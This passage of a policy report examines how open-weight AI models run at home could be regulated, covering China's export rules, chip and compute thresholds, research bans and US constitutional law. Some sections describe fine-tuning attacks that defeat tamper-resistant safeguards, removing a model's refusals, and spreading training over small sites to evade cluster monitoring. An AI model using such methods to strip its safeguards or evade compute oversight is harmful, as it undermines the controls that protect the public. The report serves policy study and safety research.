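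One part of the notice is already in force. Since 16 October, Chinese exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies before making them. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) warns companies that this duty is separate from the proposed licences, and that the promised conveniences are not exemptions they can already use. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to capture open releases. According to Akin, it is unsettled which activities companies must register.

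The consultation closed on schedule, and Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in a state-run newspaper, defended the draft as routine and friendly to open source. No final list seems to have appeared by early December. On 1 December, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) described the scope as still to be determined, and two days later Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still treated the rules as a proposal.

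Some companies restricted their models before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson report that by mid-November Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The draft may have prompted these decisions, but there were other possible reasons. Alibaba had kept some earlier top models closed, and in October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. But ChinaTalk says companies also have an incentive to rush out models before the rules take effect.

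Little has changed so far for home users outside China. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is showing that it can cut off the supply of open-weight models, but hasn't yet chosen to. A cutoff could slow the spread of new models far more than an American ban on downloading them, though developers elsewhere could still publish their own. The Chinese government would also choose which models to hold back, and might do so for reasons that have little to do with the safety of people abroad.

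### Protections that travel with the weights

How a developer makes a change like Tencent's determines whether it protects anyone once the weights are public. Training a model to refuse requests does not remove its dangerous knowledge, so researchers have tried two ways of building stronger protection into the weights.

One option is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They used software to remove documents related to biological threats from the training text, then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, with no visible loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject, as an attacker might. The protection held up substantially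 through 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand.

That is a real improvement, but it takes surprisingly little computing power to train on that much text. By the approximation used earlier for fine-tuning:

6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 300 million tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

A gaming card sustaining 10^14 operations a second would finish it in about a day and a half. An attacker's main difficulty is more likely to be collecting hundreds of millions of tokens of relevant text and judging its quality. Filtering may therefore stop an amateur in biology who is good with computers, the kind of person at issue in the wet-lab trial, but it would probably not stop an expert or a state.

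The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool. Filtering delays a home user only if the missing material is hard to find elsewhere. Filtering suits biology much better than hacking, because attacking software takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. *The Open-Weight Problem* calls filtering promising but early-stage, and notes that researchers have tested it only at relatively small scales.

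The other method is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the dangerous ability stays suppressed afterwards. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi and colleagues re-examined this and another defence and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. An attacker who has the weights can keep trying new attacks in private indefinitely, including ones the developer didn't think to train against.

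Neither method requires anyone to watch home users, and someone who wants a model for coding or translation would hardly notice the difference. A home researcher studying biological risks would have a less useful model. But the developer has to choose the protection before training, and it has no effect on models that people already have. In late 2022, for example, Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for its image model Stable Diffusion 2.0, and many users stayed with version 1.5.

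## Would limits on chips or research reach a home user?

Existing and proposed limits on AI chips would affect almost no home users, because they apply to large clusters of hardware and to the training of new models. A ban on AI research could affect someone with a single computer much sooner.

### Why regulators look to chips

Unlike a file of weights, a chip has to be manufactured, sold and shipped, and few companies can make the best ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how narrow the supply chain is. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, two or three firms dominate the market for the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.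 China is building its own supply chain, but governments could still monitor this handful of companies far more easily than millions of home computers.

Smaller clusters are harder for authorities to find, and a typical home user has only one or two chips. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100.

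### How much hardware the limits allow

The strictest proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. It argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like today's methods. Two of its leaders made that case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, they suggest making it illegal for individuals to own more than "(say) eight" unmonitored H100s. They don't claim that nine would be dangerous, but argue that a limit set too low would hamper a few people's interesting projects, while one set too high would end in everyone's death. Someone who thinks superintelligence is much further off, or less deadly, would give those projects more weight.

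Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, drafted a full treaty in November 2025, to be led by the United States and China. They set the limit at 16 H100s or the equivalent in other chips, and suggest it might later have to fall to eight. Any larger group of chips would have to be in a registered facility open to inspectors. They concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

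The American chip rule of 16 November 2026 has a much higher limit and a different purpose. The Commerce Department's export bureau wants to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect three days later (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a company based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). The total can also be spread over linked data centres (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). TechCrunch, quoted in The Vanguard USA (2026), converts the limit to about 750 H100s.

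TPP also makes it possible to compare these limits with a gaming card. It is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Scher and colleagues give an H100 as 15,840. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations a second, but that figure includes a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the count. Without the shortcut:

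1,676 × 4 = 6,704 TPP, and 6,704 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 0.42 H100s

| Hardware | In H100s | In RTX 5090 cards |
|---|---|---|
| One gaming card | 0.42 | 1 |
| Enough to run GLM-5.3 at 4 bits | 2.5 | 6 |
| Limit suggested on the book's website | 8 | 19 to exceed it |
| Enough to hold a 2-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits | 13.5 | 32 |
| Limit in MIRI's draft treaty | 16 | 38 to exceed it |
| Trigger of the US rule | about 750 | about 1,790 |

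MIRI treats its limits as too high for ordinary people to reach. The book's website prices nine H100s at $270,000 or more, and Scher and colleagues put 16 at about $500,000. But their definition of an AI chip includes graphics cards, and gaming cards are much cheaper. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of up to $2,500 each, 19 cards would reach the website's limit for under $50,000, and 38 would reach the treaty's for under $100,000. A wealthy enthusiast who bought 32 cards to run one of the largest open models would be within the treaty's limit but well over the website's. Few such people exist, partly because 38 cards can draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as eleven 2-kilowatt heaters.

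Anyone over the treaty's limit would have to declare their chips, and the authorities might move them to a monitored data centre. The chips would still belong to the owner, who could use them remotely for permitted work but couldn't scrap even a broken chip without official supervision.

The US rule places no duty on someone running a model at home in America. It requires chip exporters, foreign factories and data centres to check customers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which could make the fastest gaming cards harder to buy there unless officials exempt them. American export controls had a similar effect in 2023, when they covered the RTX 4090 and Nvidia brought out a slightly slower version for Chinese gamers.

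### Why training limits miss running and fine-tuning

Other thresholds count the operations used to train a model, whatever hardware does the work. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a training run might keep it at 40% of that speed. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so eight H100s would perform:

8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 10^23 FLOP a year

That is a thousandth of the 10^26 operations at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. The table compares the main thresholds with these eight chips and with a gaming card that sustains 10^14 operations a second.

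| Training threshold | Eight H100s | One gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22: needs approval and monitoring (MIRI draft) | 5 weeks | 3 years |
| 10^23: ban on further training of an existing model (MIRI draft) | 1 year | 30 years |
| 10^24: ban on training a new model (MIRI draft) | 10 years | 300 years |
| 10^25: EU presumption of systemic risk | 100 years | 3,000 years |
| 10^26: California's SB 53 | 1,000 years | 30,000 years |

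Running a downloaded model doesn't count towards any of these totals, because it doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning does count in MIRI's draft, but the hobbyist's run in the earlier example took only about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP, so 6,000 such runs would fit under even the lowest threshold. Retraining a *Deep Ignorance* model on the biology filtered out of its training data would also fall far short of that threshold. The thresholds would therefore do almost nothing to stop a person from misusing an open-weight model at home.

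This is deliberate, because MIRI designed its limits to stop companies from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public, and aim only to prevent large modifications to them. They also warn that once someone trains a model that is catastrophically dangerous merely to run, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would take more invasive measures. This is one reason they want to stop early. Each more capable release therefore weakens the case for regulating only large clusters.

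The training ban would still affect home users, because it would cut off the supply of better models. Google trained Gemma 3 27B, which fits on one gaming card, on 14 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, that took 6 × 27 billion × 14 trillion, or about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice what the draft would allow. People could keep Gemma but might never get an openly released successor trained at that scale. Offenders would lose the same future models, without anyone having to search a home. Cutting off those models is probably the most important way chip and training limits could reduce misuse.

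### Why the limits would have to fall

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over what people can build, regulators would have to reduce the permitted cluster size by the same factor. If that continued, they write, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous". They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and call it "certainly not morally desirable" to try. The book's website also says that the period in which AI needs enormous computing power "won't last forever".

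A rough calculation shows how soon the limit would reach a home. It has to fall from 16 H100s to the 0.42 of one RTX 5090, a factor of about 38:

years ≈ ln(38) ÷ ln(yearly improvement)

With a threefold improvement each year, it would take 3.3 years. Chips also get cheaper. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses an estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.37 times as much AI computing power as the year before. If gaming cards improve at that rate too, the combined factor is about 4.1 a year and the time falls to 2.6 years.

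MIRI proposes restricting research into both algorithms and chips, but nobody expects the restrictions to work completely. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, corresponded with Scher and colleagues about their treaty and assumed that algorithms would still improve by 50% a year and hardware by 6%. At those rates, the limit would fall to one gaming card in about eight years, but Scher and colleagues say the halt might have to last for decades.

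These dates don't predict when a home computer becomes dangerous. MIRI considers training on 16 H100s probably low-risk today, so the limit includes some margin, though nobody knows how much. A gaming card also has only 32 GB of memory, compared with 1,280 GB for 16 H100s, and some improvements found on large clusters may not help on small machines. Sudden advances, however, could shorten the time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth of ordinary progress.

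### Spreading the work over many sites

A limit on cluster size also assumes that large training runs need large clusters. The chips in a training run usually exchange data constantly over very fast connections, but newer methods let separate sites work alone for a while and then combine their results over ordinary internet connections. In May 2026, Rahman modelled whether a well-funded developer could use such methods to train a large model within two years without any site exceeding 16 H100s.

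The hardware would cost an estimated $1.6 million to pass 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. At 10^25, working this way would cost about three times as much as using one large cluster. Rahman therefore concludes that cluster registration would not by itself stop a determined company or state.

The lowest figure is the most reliable, because the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of 10^24. But Rahman's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model training side by side, and he extrapolates to as many as 250 times that number. He warns that the exact values become very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. The analysis also assumes that the developer has enough good training text and escapes detection throughout.

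A hobbyist still could not afford a forbidden training run, since even the cheapest costs as much as 640 gaming cards. The countermeasures matter more to people at home. Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic would probably fail, because a site can use less bandwidth than an average American household. He favours a registry that records who owns chips and when they change hands, backed by inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and limits on memory as well as speed. A registry of every chip would include gaming cards. A low enough memory limit might also catch the desktop machines with unusually large memories that some people buy to run big models slowly.

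MIRI's treaty would affect ordinary buyers less. Under it, governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, and a single RTX 5090 is less than half that. However, its definition of a cluster includes chips in different places that are "networked to perform workloads together". If 38 hobbyists with one RTX 5090 each pooled their cards to train a model over the internet, they would exceed the limit. The same wording would also make Rahman's dispersed sites illegal, so the weakness he found is mainly in detection.

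### Controls built into a home card

Manufacturers could build the controls into the chip, the fallback that Ansari suggests for local use. Besides the signed statements that Gomes favours, researchers have proposed two main designs:

- **Location checks.** Servers at known places send the chip a coded challenge. No signal travels faster than light, so the time the chip takes to answer limits how far away it can be.
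- **Licences.** The chip needs a permit that expires, and it stops working unless an authority renews the permit.

Location checks suit data centres better than homes. Rahman notes that if a large number of chips stopped reporting, authorities would know something was wrong. But home computers would stop reporting every night when their owners switched them off, and authorities couldn't tell a person who keeps a machine offline for privacy from one who is hiding something.

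Licences would be more effective, because even an offline card would eventually stop working. But a licence for the whole card would also cover games and video editing, and a failure in the licensing system could disable millions of computers. Restricting only AI work is difficult, because many games now sharpen the picture with a small neural network that runs on the same circuits as a language model. MIRI's draft mentions a less drastic measure for data centres, which is to slow the links between chips so that they can run models but not train them efficiently, but this would not affect a computer with one card.

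Nvidia has already tried to block one kind of work on gaming cards. In 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up its stock, it released the RTX 3060 with software that detected Ethereum mining and halved the mining speed. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the limit, and by May 2022 a mining company offered software that restored full speed on most of the restricted cards. Nvidia hadn't designed the limit to resist a determined attacker, so a better one might last longer, but it would still have to work for years on cards that their owners can take apart.

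Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls secure enough to resist covert tampering by capable states, and they knew of little progress since. They also note that owners might decline to install updates. Cards already sold would have no such controls.

### What a research ban would cover

MIRI wants to restrict research so that nobody has to monitor home computers, but for a private researcher a research ban may be the more intrusive part of the plan. The draft would restrict four kinds of work:

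- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable, or dramatically cheaper to develop
- ways of spreading training over many places, or of avoiding the treaty's thresholds
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient AI chip designs

The treaty's technical agency would sort this research into "controlled" work, which governments must monitor, and "banned" work, which they must prevent. The treaty would also prohibit helping banned research, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

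The restrictions would have some odd results for someone with one computer. A hobbyist who fine-tunes Qwen to see how easily its refusals can be removed would probably break no rule, because the experiment doesn't make the model more capable. Teaching it better Dutch would probably be legal too. But a hobbyist who found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power would break the treaty's rules. This part of the treaty applies however little hardware someone has, and people with small machines have good reason to look for such savings.

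QLoRA, a fine-tuning method published in 2023, shows how hard it would be to decide which research to restrict. University researchers used it to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single professional graphics card with 48 GB of memory, where the usual method needed more than 780 GB. Hobbyists soon used it on smaller models at home. Regulators could treat such a method as a harmless convenience or as a large reduction in the resources AI development needs.

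It is also unclear whether limits would cover research on what happens inside a model. Safety researchers rely on this research, and MIRI wants work on making AI safe to continue. But the book's website warns that people could study existing models, learn something about how intelligence works and use it to invent more efficient algorithms. A private researcher might not know until an experiment was finished whether it would help make AI safer or lead to a more efficient algorithm.

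### Who would decide, and how would anyone check?

The technical agency's research division would interpret the boundaries, and researchers could ask it for a ruling. If delay posed a security risk, the agency's director could change the boundaries immediately for 30 days. After that, the change would need approval from an executive council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. The draft's dispute procedure is for governments, so a hobbyist who disagreed with a ruling could appeal only as their own country's law allowed.

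Each country would also have a domestic agency to explain the rules to researchers and penalise those who broke them. The agency would run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, and a hobbyist who stumbled on a cheaper training method would be expected to report it there instead of posting it online. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is an American precedent. It restricts information about nuclear weapons from the moment anyone, including a private person, creates it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional.

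To check that other countries were complying, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or related ones. They would monitor where these researchers worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because there are so few key people. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced models.

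These methods work much better on professionals than on hobbyists. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, far too many to interview. Someone working alone has no employer to audit and no colleagues to report them. According to the draft, a project on a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

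They suggest that governments start with funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Hobbyists don't need grants, so the restriction on publishing would affect them more. It would be fairly easy to enforce against anyone who posted under their own name, and it would change home research greatly, since people on forums such as r/LocalLLaMA learn largely by sharing methods and results. It might also achieve most of what MIRI wants from hobbyists, because as long as the most capable models need large clusters, a discovery that stays on one person's computer does little to advance them.

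## Do free-speech and "right to compute" laws protect running a model?

In the United States, these laws probably protect some of it. The First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech", strongly protects a hobbyist who publishes an account of an experiment. Its protection is weaker and much less certain for someone who publishes weights, downloads them or runs them at home. No court appears to have ruled on whether weights are speech, a question Trevino and Nikolich (2026) explore in *Securing the Weights*. Lawyers therefore argue mostly about how far older cases on encryption, DVDs and obscene films apply. State "right to compute" laws offer separate protection, but only against state and local government.

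### Publishing weights

People who think weights are speech usually start from a few lawsuits over source code, the text that programmers write. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reviews these cases and argues the opposite. The best known involves Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. American export rules covered encryption, and the State Department refused to let him publish the code or his paper about it. Bernstein sued, and in 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that his source code was speech because cryptographers use code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations.

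The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, and the government settled before they did. *Bernstein* therefore has no legal force, although other courts often cite it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that judges should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it.

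Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that people don't use weights to communicate with each other. A programmer can read a short program and see how it works, but even an expert learns almost nothing from several billion numbers. Because the numbers are there to make a computer do something, they are more like object code, the ones and zeros into which a computer translates a program, which the Ninth Circuit expressly left out of its ruling. Some people reply that weights convey information about how the model works. Rozenshtein answers with an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. A padlock isn't speech, even though taking it apart is the best way to learn how it works.

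Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, sees weights as data that encode a huge body of human writing chosen with some care by the developer. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated compiling other people's speech as a form of expression, and Paradis thinks compiling a model's training text should be treated the same way. He points out that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's. He doesn't think it matters that people can't read raw weights, since they can't read the marks on a CD-ROM either.

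The comparison with a CD-ROM is the weakest part of this argument. A computer reads back exactly what somebody put on the disc, whereas a model produces sentences nobody has written before. Paradis accepts this difference but thinks it doesn't matter under existing law. His argument seems strongest for a model deliberately trained to express a point of view, and weaker for one meant to write software.

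If Paradis is right, the government would have to justify a ban much more thoroughly. A law that doesn't restrict speech or any other fundamental right needs little more than a rational connection to a legitimate aim. When a law targets what something does and burdens speech only incidentally, judges usually apply intermediate scrutiny. The law must then serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and burden speech no more than that interest requires. A law aimed at speech itself usually faces strict scrutiny, so it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In practice, the government has to explain why a less restrictive measure wouldn't work.

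Code can count as speech and still be restricted. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that the First Amendment applied to a program for unlocking DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein think a safety law for AI models would pass the same test. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, they compare such a law to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. They accept that the government couldn't forbid AI systems to criticise it.

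The choice between these tests matters most where the evidence is thin. Preventing bioterrorism is surely a compelling interest, so a ban on a dangerous model could in principle survive either test. But under strict scrutiny, a judge would want to know how much the model helps a novice, which the wet-lab trial couldn't settle. The judge would also want to know why the government couldn't screen DNA orders instead. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government doesn't have to choose the least restrictive measure.

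Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, take nearly the opposite position to Paradis. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, but not the weights, because people write, read and discuss algorithms. Paradis would give the weights full protection and treat most algorithms as instructions, which the government can regulate more easily. Mark and Scher ask whether people use something to communicate, while Paradis asks whether human speech and judgement went into it. The courts have mostly asked the first question about software, so they seem more likely to rule against protecting weights. But *NetChoice*, which is newer than any of the encryption cases, gives Paradis a serious argument.

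### Downloading weights

Someone who downloads a model can rely on the right to receive ideas, which doesn't depend on the sender having any rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it. A ban on downloading Chinese models, or a rule requiring people to identify themselves first, would raise some of the same concerns. In *AI & the First Amendment*, a presentation to Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) lists the right to receive information among the protections relevant to AI and counts ordinary users among the people the First Amendment protects.

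But Lamont's mail was something to read. If weights are a kind of machine, downloading them is more like importing one. Even for material that people read or watch, a right to keep it doesn't include a right to obtain it. In 1973 the Supreme Court allowed the government to ban imports of obscene films, even for private use at home. In 2025, in *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit upheld a man's conviction for receiving obscene anime images of fictional children.

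Rozenshtein concedes that limits on distributing weights may violate users' rights if they stop people from using a model. The government couldn't ban the sale of a video game, for example, even though the object code on the disc isn't itself speech. He doesn't expect this to matter much, because most people use closed models or run models on somebody else's servers. But home users need the weights themselves, such as a therapist who wants to keep patients' words on her own machine or a researcher who wants to see what happens inside the model. *Public Interest Comment* (2024), from the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology non-profit, argues more broadly that the First Amendment limits restrictions on using open models as well as on publishing them.

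### Running a model at home

The best precedent for someone who runs a model alone is *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). Police found obscene films in Robert Stanley's home, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. Obscenity normally has no First Amendment protection, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because "a State has no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house" what to read or watch. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court let states ban the possession of sexual images of real children because a ban could shrink the market for images made by abusing them. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it refused to extend that reasoning to computer-generated images made without any real child.

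All three cases came up in the prosecution of Steven Anderegg, the Wisconsin engineer who allegedly made sexual images of children with Stable Diffusion. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Lee (2026) wrote for a three-judge Seventh Circuit panel that upheld the dismissal of the charge that he possessed obscene images. The government had conceded that the images didn't depict any real child, but argued that such images still help abusers groom children, may make abuse seem normal and support the market for real images. It also argued that they had become so realistic that prosecutors would struggle to prove which images were real.

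The judges answered that the Supreme Court had rejected all of these arguments in 2002 and that a lower court had to follow it, though they had misgivings about doing so. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reprints the opinion and a separate one in which two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court for more guidance, because AI images are now so hard to tell from photographs. The 2002 decision left room for the government to win with stronger evidence that virtual images lead to the abuse of real children. The Seventh Circuit complained that the government had only repeated its old arguments, and the court's own review of the research was inconclusive.

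*Anderegg* gives home users only limited protection. The charges of producing and distributing the images still stand, and running an image model means producing images. Someone may therefore have a right to keep an obscene picture at home but still face prison for making it there. The decision also binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

*Stanley* was about films, so a court would have to extend it to cover model weights, which generate text when run. A home user could argue that asking a model questions and reading the answers is much like reading a book alone, and that the state shouldn't be able to ban the only means of getting the text. But the Court said in *Stanley* that states could still ban keeping drugs or guns at home, and that there might be compelling reasons to ban possession of some documents, such as defence secrets. A judge who thought of a model as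 a tool for making pathogens might treat it like any of these, although people could use the same file to write horror stories or to plan an attack.

Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks the text a model produces isn't protected speech because it is nobody's speech. A chatbot can produce almost any statement, including many that neither its developer nor its user has thought of or agrees with, and Salib argues that a developer is no more the author of its answers than a parent is of what a child says. Mark and Scher think instead that when someone uses a model to write, the result is probably that person's speech, even if the model distorts what they meant.

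A home user who only reads the answers doesn't need to settle who the speaker is. Mark and Scher cite Eugene Volokh, another First Amendment scholar, who notes that the Supreme Court has protected even the words of dead people because listeners benefit from them. Salib also accepts that the First Amendment gives some protection to listening, and to tools such as loudspeakers that help people speak, but he considers it weaker than the protection for speech itself. A city can limit a loudspeaker's volume, for instance, and on his theory the government could probably ban a dangerous model as long as it wasn't trying to suppress particular ideas.

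### Publishing research and licensing models

The hobbyist from earlier, who removes Qwen's refusals and posts the results, would have the most protection for the write-up, which is speech on any of these theories. A script that others could use to repeat the experiment would have somewhat less, because source code also performs a function. The modified weights would have the least, unless Paradis is right.

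Research bans like the one in MIRI's draft treaty would also cover write-ups. Mark and Scher say that a scheme for classifying AI research as secret would be a "classic prior restraint", a government order that forbids publication in advance. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. To justify one, the government has to show that publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. It couldn't show this in 1971 for the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

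The government did better in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work. A federal judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. A cheaper way to train AI models would be harder to suppress than a bomb design, because somebody would still have to use the method to build something dangerous, perhaps years later, and most people who used it would have harmless aims. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, the harm would be irreparable, but the government would also have to convince a judge that it was immediate.

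Scher helped draft the treaty, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate this obstacle. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), which presents the same work on MIRI's website, warns that the work is only a starting point because law is outside the expertise of the team that supervised it.

The government has more room to punish people after they publish, especially for practical instructions. Paradis notes that appeals courts have given regulators considerable leeway over instructions for making illegal drugs, evading tax and carrying out contract killings. A home researcher who reports that a model explained how to make a nerve agent therefore takes much less legal risk than one who posts the explanation.

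A licence to publish weights would also be a prior restraint if weights are speech. The kind of mandatory testing MacCarthy wants would amount to such a licence, because a developer couldn't release a model until it had passed. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow this as an "administrative" prior restraint, which they consider much easier to defend than a ban on publishing research. The usual model for these schemes is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court said such a board must decide quickly and, if it wants to ban a film, must itself go to court and prove its case.

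Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme. This is a sensible precaution, because the scheme would be more likely to survive if a court later sided with Paradis. Rules like those in *Freedman* would also help small developers and hobbyists, who don't have the money to wait a year for a regulator's decision and then sue.

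### Montana's "right to compute"

Right-to-compute laws try to protect computing whether or not it counts as speech. Montana passed the first in April 2025. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), government restrictions on people's freedom "to privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes" must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". That is essentially strict scrutiny, and the word "demonstrably" suggests that the government must produce evidence.

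An awkward clause between those two phrases refers to infringement of citizens' "fundamental rights to property and free expression". If the clause describes all restrictions on lawful computing, the strict test applies to all of them. If it sets a condition, a home user would first have to show that a restriction infringed one of those rights, which could reopen the argument about speech. The first reading fits the law's purpose better, but the wording allows both.

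If a Montana agency banned everyone from running GLM-5.3 because hackers might use it, a programmer who used the model to find bugs in her own software could challenge the ban. The agency might reply that the ban had made her purpose unlawful. A judge would probably reject that argument, because it would let the government avoid the test just by banning an activity.

Preventing computer break-ins is probably a compelling interest, but the agency would struggle to show that its ban was necessary. Hacking is already a crime, other models have similar abilities, and determined hackers would keep their copies. The ban is also not narrow, since it covers every lawful user. A ban on image models adapted to make sexual images of real children would have a much better chance of being upheld, since such models have few lawful uses.

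The same test could also block a reasonable precaution. Few government interests are more compelling than preventing biological attacks. But if the best evidence were as inconclusive as the wet-lab trial's, an agency might not be able to show that a ban was necessary until someone had used the model in an attack.

*Right to compute moves forward in other states*, a post from the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, describes similar bills in Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina in early 2026. Ohio's bill had received four committee hearings, New Hampshire's had received one, and South Carolina's had gone to a committee. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has a similar model Right to Compute Act.

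Some New Hampshire legislators also want to put the right to compute in the state's constitution. This would make it much stronger, because a legislature can repeal or override an ordinary statute. If Montana's legislature banned GLM-5.3, judges would normally apply the ban over the state's right-to-compute statute, because the ban would be newer and more specific. Montana's statute therefore mainly restrains state agencies and local governments.

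One objection to these laws is that they mainly protect companies. Supporters have given this objection some basis, since the Mackinac Center praises Montana's law for assuring AI businesses that the state will protect their right to innovate. The testimony against Ohio's bill was about data centres' water use, which has nothing to do with home users. A company could also use the strict test to challenge safety rules that apply only to large developers.

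Supporters can reply that Montana's test protects anyone who owns a computer, however small. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, quoted by the Mackinac Center, says Ohio's bill would make the government justify its restrictions while leaving fraud, deception and harassment illegal. Home users would get a real defence against future state bans, but companies will probably benefit first, because the state AI safety laws passed so far don't restrict home users.

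None of these state laws can block a valid federal law. If Congress passed Hawley's bill and it covered downloads, a Montanan who downloaded a Chinese model couldn't use the state's right to compute as a defence. Montana could refuse to let its police help, because the federal government can't force states to enforce federal law. States that have legalised cannabis rely on the same rule, but it doesn't stop federal agents from making arrests themselves. Right-to-compute laws restrict only governments, so Hugging Face could still remove a model and Nvidia could sell a card designed not to run it.

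## When may the state search or monitor a home computer?

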